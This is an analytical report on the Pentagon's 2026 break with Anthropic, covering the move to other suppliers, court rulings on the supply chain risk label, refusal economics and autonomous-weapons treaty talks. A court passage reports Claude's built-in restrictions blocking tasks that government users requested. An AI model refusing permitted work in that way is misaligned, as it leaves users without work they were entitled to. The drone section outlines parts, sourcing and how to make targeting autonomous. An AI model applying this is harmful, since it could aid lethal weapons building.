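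Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping the model takes minutes, but any replacement first had to pass security reviews, and staff had built a great deal around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ, and the head of one contractor expected certifying a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

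On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Martin (2026) quotes their shared condition, "lawful operational use", in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Oracle then became the eighth company, but it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation for classified networks.

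Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that Claude had already been replaced with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). On these accounts the change took about seven months, within the six to nine that a guest on PBS had predicted.

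Both men had reasons to say it went well, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. Two weeks after Sankar's interview, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March. Most probably the military had other models running by the autumn, though outsiders cannot tell how well they worked.

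### What the switch cost

There seems to be no public total for the cost. The early losses were mostly staff time. An official told Reuters that people had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, in some cases with Microsoft Excel. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had created, and some deliberately delayed because they expected the two sides to settle.

Opinions of the replacements differ. In March a contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents, so the gap is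 weak evidence about the models.

The dispute also made the next refusal less effective. Michael concluded that relying on one partner had been irresponsible, and defence officials wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*. Sankar says people building applications on Maven now choose among several models. If the supplier of one model refuses next year, the Pentagon can probably switch to another much faster than in 2026.

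### The parts of an autonomous weapon

Claude was never the part of a weapon that finds and hits a target. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it had no connection to "effectors", meaning it could not send a command to a weapon. A small autonomous attack drone needs an airframe, motors and these five things:

| Part | What it does | Where a builder can get it |
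|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Film the ground in visible light or heat | Makers of security, car and drone cameras |
| Recognition model | Finds and labels objects in each image | Free published models, retrained on military pictures |
| Navigation | Keeps track of position, by satellite, motion sensors or matching the view to a stored map | Civilian drone and phone suppliers |
| Datalink | Carries orders out and video back | Radio makers, mobile and satellite networks |
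| Munition | Destroys the target | Arms makers and army workshops |

The recognition model draws a box around each object in the camera image and gives it a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 0.87". Tracking software follows the chosen box from frame to frame, and the autopilot steers to keep it in the centre until the drone hits. On many drones in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the box and the software takes over for the last few hundred metres, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The Pentagon defines this as semi-autonomous, but the drone becomes autonomous if the software chooses any box with the right label and a high enough score. That takes a fairly small change to the program, and the drone then no longer needs the radio link after launch.

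These models are tiny. One with 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, takes up about 20 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A language model with 500 billion parameters would need about a terabyte, far more than the computer on a small drone can hold.

Language models are used earlier, when staff plan an operation. Claude, running inside Maven, helped with targeting and target prioritisation in Iran, according to Capital Brief. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He also said that AI does not pick the targets. But four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, so the planner could not have judged the targets individually unless other people had examined them beforehand.

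A language model can also translate a commander's orders for a group of drones. The commander says "search the tree line", the model turns this into tasks, and more conventional software divides them among the aircraft. xAI entered the Pentagon's contest for such technology. OpenAI took a limited part, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios. A refusal by language model developers could therefore make large, coordinated attacks harder to organise, but it would not stop anyone from building a single drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

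### The specialist makers

Many companies already sell the parts that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not make. In the United States, Anduril makes attack drones and the software that links them, and Shield AI sells a program that flies aircraft without GPS or a datalink. Helsing, in Germany, makes the HX-2 strike drone and says that a person stays in control of its decisions. Ukraine has dozens of suppliers, including The Fourth Law, whose add-on module guides cheap drones on their final approach, and Swarmer, which writes software for groups of drones. Russia's ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov group, makes the Lancet attack drone. In China, state-owned companies such as Norinco do much of the work.

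Few of these companies are likely to refuse. Weapons are their main business, and the Ukrainian ones are helping to defend their own country. State-owned makers have no private shareholders to embarrass, and the lack of such shareholders also protected cluster munition producers in Israel.

Makers of general-purpose parts might refuse, but they would struggle to enforce the refusal. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Three years later, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the computer in Russia's V2U drone was a Chinese board carrying an Nvidia module, a type hobbyists also use. Landmine makers had obtained Motorola's chips through distributors in much the same way.

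### Models that no developer can withdraw

Anthropic runs Claude on servers that it or its partners control, so it can end a customer's access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can forbid military use in the licence, but it cannot end anyone's access to a downloaded copy and usually cannot find out who is using the model.

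Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had nevertheless adapted one for intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but could not undo it. Within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors. The ban had therefore mainly excluded the American military, which was the most likely to obey it. The Pentagon now uses open-weight models too, including Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan. Michael described open models as a new and separate path for the department, alongside proprietary ones.

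The recognition models used on drones have been freely available for even longer. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular family of these models, said in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy. His refusal was more complete than any AI company's, but other researchers released an improved version of YOLO two months later.

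### The arithmetic of denial

Suppose a military can buy from *n* suppliers, each of which independently refuses with probability *p*. The military goes without the product only if all of them refuse, which has probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | 2 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 8 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| 50 per cent | 25% | 3% | 0.4% |

With eight suppliers, each must be about 92 per cent likely to refuse for denial to have an even chance of succeeding. The May agreements do not quite fit this example, because Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon mainly provide computing services. The number of suppliers offering suitable models of their own may be closer to five. If each of those five had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, denial would still fail about 97 per cent of the time.

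The real suppliers also differ in how likely they are to refuse, so the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate probabilities, and the most willing supplier matters most. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms early, so its probability of refusing was close to zero, which makes the product close to zero however firm the others are. A usable open-weight model has the same effect.

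*n* does not stay fixed either, because a refusal creates an opening that brings in suppliers who would otherwise have stayed small or stayed away. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies after the Pentagon removed Anthropic. Toh and Mullins note that when Google left Maven, Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai joined Palantir in filling the gap.

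Opponents of autonomous weapons can take some encouragement from the formula, because they only have to deny one of the parts a weapon needs. If only two companies made an essential part and each had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 25 per cent chance that both refused. Campaigners would do better to look for such a part than to try to persuade every AI developer. None of the five parts in a small drone seems to have few enough makers, though advanced chips come closest.

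### Coordination, rivalry and antitrust

Independence is what makes the numbers so low. Suppose instead that with probability *c* the suppliers all follow one common decision, and otherwise choose separately. The chance of denial becomes

*c* · *p* + (1 − *c*) · *p*ⁿ

With eight suppliers, *p* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.5, the chance that all of them refuse is about 25 per cent, about 64 times the chance without coordination. But companies can also agree to supply, so the chance that at least one refuses falls from over 99 per cent to about 75 per cent. Coordination therefore helps if the goal is to deny the military the technology, but it may hurt if the goal is mainly to have a company visibly refuse and add to the stigma.

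Competition makes it harder for companies to refuse together. If eight companies share the work, each might get an eighth of it, but if seven refuse, the one that still supplies gets all of it. The incentive to supply is therefore strongest when the refusals are closest to keeping the technology from the military. Google and OpenAI employees tried to solve this problem with their joint letter.

The rewards for supplying the military are also growing. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to include a separate line for autonomy, at $13.4 billion, which is 67 times the maximum value of Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A permanent command would have its own staff and budget, and commanders who argue for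 more such weapons. Suppliers that refused would lose a long-term customer, which would cost them much more than giving up one experimental contract.

American companies that agreed to refuse would also risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some boycotts by competitors without weighing their benefits. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had stopped taking new cases defending the poor until the city raised their fees. It did so even though their customer was a government and they argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor.

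AI companies could reply that they want to limit weapons, not make more money, and a court might then weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The outcome is uncertain. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The government would also be deciding whether to prosecute companies that were boycotting it.

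A company can legally set a limit on its own, announce it and hope that others copy it, as many mine suppliers copied Motorola. Competitors can also jointly ask Congress to impose the limit on all of them. The joint request is legally safer, and a statute would also remove the incentive to abandon the limit.

### Dow's napalm and DJI's drones

Dow Chemical became the best-known supplier of napalm, a jellied fuel used in firebombs, during the Vietnam War. Students across the United States protested against its campus recruiters. Dow defended the work as a duty to the government, although napalm made up well under 1 per cent of its sales. In 1969 it lost the contract to a lower bidder, American Electric. Some people suspected that Dow had bid high on purpose, but the company never publicly refused to make napalm. American aircraft kept dropping napalm until the United States left the war in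 1973.

This did not keep napalm from the military, because napalm is simple to make and a replacement supplier was ready. The protests did help give napalm the notoriety that led to the 1980 restrictions on incendiary weapons. The stigma still embarrassed American officials in 2003, when they denied using napalm in Iraq and later explained that their firebombs contained a different fuel. The protesters deserve more of the credit for that stigma than Dow, which had defended the product.

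On 26 April 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, acted on its own and suspended business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. It said that it opposed the use of its products to cause harm. Both armies still kept flying DJI drones in large numbers. Volunteers and dealers bought them in other countries and brought them in, and DJI could not control what happened to a drone after a shop in Warsaw or Dubai had sold it.

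The suspension made drones harder to get, and Ukraine had other reasons to want its own supply, including Chinese export controls. By 2024 its manufacturers were making more than a million drones a year, many with Chinese motors and electronics. An open-weight model is like a DJI drone in that its maker no longer controls it after release. A company that hosts its own model has more control than DJI did, but its customer can go to a competitor, as Dow's did.

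### Delay, quality and cost

A refusal can matter even if the military eventually gets the technology, because it can cause delays, raise costs and leave the military with a worse product. An autonomous weapon that relies on a weaker model might fail the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, which would postpone approval and give opponents more time to negotiate limits.

A seven-month delay gives diplomats little time. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions took 22 months from the Oslo meeting. Both were unusually fast. A delay of this length could be more useful in a national legislature, which can pass an amendment to an annual defence bill within a year.

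Lower quality can also hurt the people the refusal was meant to protect. If the most careful developer leaves, a less careful one may take over the work. Kahn worried about the transition, because users who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would be checking for those while the new model made different ones. This is a serious problem for a company that refuses because it considers the technology unreliable, unless officials use the weaker product less. The Pentagon's eagerness to adopt AI makes that doubtful.

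The delay in 2026 also came from Anthropic's deep involvement in military work. Staff had spent more than a year building systems around Claude and then had to rebuild them. A company that turns down classified work from the beginning, as Google's employees asked theirs to do in April, leaves the military with nothing to rebuild. It avoids contributing to the weapons, but it gives up the chance to slow them down by leaving. Toh and Mullins want the government to recover the ability to develop and maintain key parts of its own AI systems, which would put them under democratic control. It would also make the Pentagon less dependent on any company's consent.

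## How governments can punish a refusal, and what the courts have said

The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and bought from somebody else, as a customer usually can. But it also declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to drop the company. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts. One ruled in August 2026 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company. The other ruled in September that the military could keep Anthropic's Claude out of its systems. Both rulings matter to other suppliers, because losing every customer that works with the government is a much bigger risk than losing one contract.

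### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. With both limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it a contract. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon saw a supply chain risk before March 2026.

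On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the strategy memo: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By then Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had been negotiating for a month. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

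Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

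At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael had just described Anthropic as hostile in the memo supporting the designation, but the next day he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

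### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and fill them before other orders. The government could probably have used the act to put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers, but it is much less clear that it could have made Anthropic sell a version of Claude without the two limits. Under the regulations, a supplier can reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were such terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic's terms were not fixed, because it had already negotiated special ones for the military.

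Hegseth never used the act, so no court has settled this. Lin treated the threat to use it as evidence of motive, because using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet days later Hegseth called the company a danger.

Compulsion would undermine a refusal more than exclusion does. An excluded company still has no part in the weapon, but a compelled company would have to supply its product for the use it objected to and could only protest.

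### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic challenged the orders of 27 February and its designation under the narrower defence statute in a San Francisco district court. Challenges under the broader 2018 supply chain law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

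| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

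### Why the California judge found retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for their speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Lin found that Amodei's public statements about military AI were protected, and the government did not dispute the second point.

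Lin relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, and Lin ruled that it had not proved this.

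The designation also failed under the statute. The 2011 law targets hostile actors who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" military systems. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not an open argument over a contract clause. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. It could enforce its two limits on military use only through the contract. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Huamani reported that at a hearing in July they said AI models were too enormous and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Lin answered that this applied equally to other companies' models.

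The procedure was also flawed. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, which Lin held violated due process.

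Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it was free to choose its suppliers. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The finding on motive is open to challenge. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to a contract term, so a silent refusal might have brought some penalty too. Lin pointed out that Amodei's essay on AI risks and press coverage of the dispute came before the threat. The breadth of the measures is better evidence of retaliation, because a dispute over autonomous weapons does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why defence contractors could not use it in their civilian work.

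### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains the reasoning in detail. Under the 2018 law, a product is a supply chain risk if somebody could "manipulate" how it is built or how it runs and so "deny" the government its use. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

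Anthropic repeated that it had no remote switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the example Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

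Michael had also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Katsas called the possibility of overly constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

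The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its advocacy. The judges also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had since received the government's evidence, replied to it and lost.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the defense secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,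 likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

The majority's textual argument has some merit. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" where the older law has "an adversary" and "subvert", and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the majority's reading of the 2018 law has no obvious limit, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI runs its own filters on its own cloud and can cut off service, so it has more power to stop a model during an operation than Anthropic had. If the majority is right, OpenAI probably fits the definition at least as well, and the secretary decides whether to apply the label.

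The courts' disagreement about motive affects how a company should refuse. Lin's reasoning gives a company some protection against being punished for explaining its refusal publicly, but the majority's reasoning lets the government exclude a company for the refusal itself, whatever the company says about it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, argued that the First Amendment also protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. Accepting that argument would have protected Anthropic's limits as well as its statements about them, but Lin relied on the public statements.

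### The request for a rehearing

For now, the military and its contractors cannot use Claude in military systems, but contractors can use it in their other work, and civilian agencies can use it too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company argued the panel had let the Pentagon act without prior process despite plain evidence of retaliation. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the company's supporters include former defense secretary Leon Panetta.

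By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts gives the judges a reason to rehear this one. Observers also expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling, so neither result is final.

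### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic certainly lost the Pentagon's business. The department cancelled its contracts with the company, including one worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The larger figures are forecasts. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. But Lin blocked the measures in her case on 26 March, and in her August ruling she still described the billions as a possible future loss.

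Customers reacted before the injunction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and law firms warned defence contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which has nothing to do with weapons. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may well find that easier than proving that no employee used Claude on a military project.

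Anthropic also gained customers. Claude topped Apple's US free-app chart in the days after the break. Government lawyers cited the company's growing revenue and valuation as proof that the label had done no harm. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth they cited came after she had blocked the measures. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many customers came because of the refusal, and better models would have attracted many of them anyway.

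The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company told officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. A company with a less unusual product could not count on agencies adopting it during such a dispute.

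### Why landmine makers escaped punishment

None of the 17 companies that renounced landmines in the 1990s appears to have suffered anything comparable. The Pentagon did not plan to buy more mines, so the companies' promises did not interfere with its plans, and President Clinton had already said he wanted to see the mines eliminated. Motorola faced little worse than possible criticism in the press.

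Later refusals also went unpunished. Google left Project Maven in 2018, and in December 2022 the Pentagon gave it a share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Northrop Grumman stopped working on cluster munitions in 2021 and continued to build the Air Force's new bomber. The earlier cases are therefore a poor guide to the consequences of refusing when the military wants the product and a political leader takes offence.

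A penalty can make one refusal more persuasive, but it can also deter other companies from refusing. Though people could dismiss Motorola's pledge as a small sacrifice, it is hard to say that of Anthropic's. But campaigners against mines also needed other companies to follow Motorola, and several did because it looked safe, whereas few boards would think it safe to copy Anthropic.

Suppose a company has a $200 million contract and thinks a refusal would carry a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion in other business. The expected loss from that risk is $200 million, as much as the contract itself. A board might accept losing the contract but not the added risk, especially just before going public. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Google's decision to accept the Pentagon's terms in April fits this account, although competition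 for the contract alone might have persuaded it.

A second company would probably also conclude that it should refuse early. Anthropic's limits became a national security matter partly because the military had come to depend on Claude. A company that never takes classified work also has less to lose.

Another lesson is to avoid exceptions, because a fixed rule gives officials less reason to say that a company wants to take part in their decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them for permission to depart from one of the two limits. They may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later cited the offer as proof that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations.

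The government has also turned some of this pressure into general policy. Constantin reports that under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, suppliers must get approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic might sabotage anything. If suppliers set the rules, what the military can do will depend on the opinions of whichever firms make the best products. A future supplier could refuse to help defend an ally, and many people who admire Anthropic would object. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Thayer accepts that a company may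 criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks.

Defenders of refusal start with freedom of contract. They argue that the government may decide how to fight, but has no right to a particular company's product on whatever terms the government chooses. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from using other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Thayer's point about embedding is a fair answer, since the military could not replace Claude overnight. But the limits had been in the contract from the beginning, so the Pentagon knew about them when it built its systems around Claude.

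A second reply is that developers know their products' faults. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from how the models behaved in testing, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's military expertise. This argument supports warning the Pentagon more than it supports a veto, because the Pentagon also tests the models and could decide to accept a risk that the developer would not.

The strongest reply is that Congress has never decided whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The relevant rule is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite, so "any lawful use" largely means any use the department allows itself. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Elected officials should decide these questions, but Congress is elected too, and a company that refuses until Congress votes is not overruling it. If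 Congress did authorise fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic could still decline to supply them, but it could no longer defend the refusal as filling a gap in the law.

### What Congress could change

A statute requiring a person to approve each lethal attack would reach much further than any company's refusal. An "any lawful use" term allows only what the law allows, so the requirement would apply under every contract with that term, including those of companies that never objected. It would also give effect to OpenAI's exception, which applies only where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon could no longer avoid the restriction by finding a more willing supplier.

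Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. Anthropic had refused to give way on two of these three subjects a few weeks earlier. This is some evidence that a company's limits can set a precedent for lawmakers, although Slotkin is a former Pentagon official and would have known about autonomous weapons anyway.

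The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill is much more modest, because it would write into law the directive's human-judgment rule, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

Other proposals would protect the companies. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed amending the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from retaliating against developers that restrict risky uses of their technology. Congress could also adopt Henderson's reading by adding a few words to the 2018 law so that "manipulate" covers only deceptive or malicious acts. Either change would make refusing less dangerous for a company, but the Pentagon could still buy from another with no objections.

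None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

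## Whether refusals could grow into a treaty on autonomous weapons

A vote in Congress would bind only the United States. Binding other countries' armies would require an international agreement, and governments have been discussing one in Geneva since 2013. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

### Thirteen years of talks

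Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where consensus rules prevented a ban on landmines in 1996. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. They held one each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 this group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles.

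Members did not tell the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA (2025)), until 2023. The experts met for ten days a year. Progress elsewhere in the CCW was slow. The members' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. States would also have to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, and restrict the weapons' targets to military objects.

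The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, but they had to cut text to reach agreement. A week later, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on a weapon changing its own mission. The experts also dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons, although the ICRC said it had wide support.

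The experts did agree to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and timing. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which may be why the American delegate welcomed the description warmly.

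### What members decided in November

Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they did agree on what the experts should do next. The most detailed account of that decision is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

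| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
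| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

Under the decision, the experts will draft the instrument and then recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the instrument's elements. But the experts must still work by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

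António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. In March the experts' chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the deadline would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### Who wants a treaty

The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. Russia's delegate said in September that Moscow saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control.

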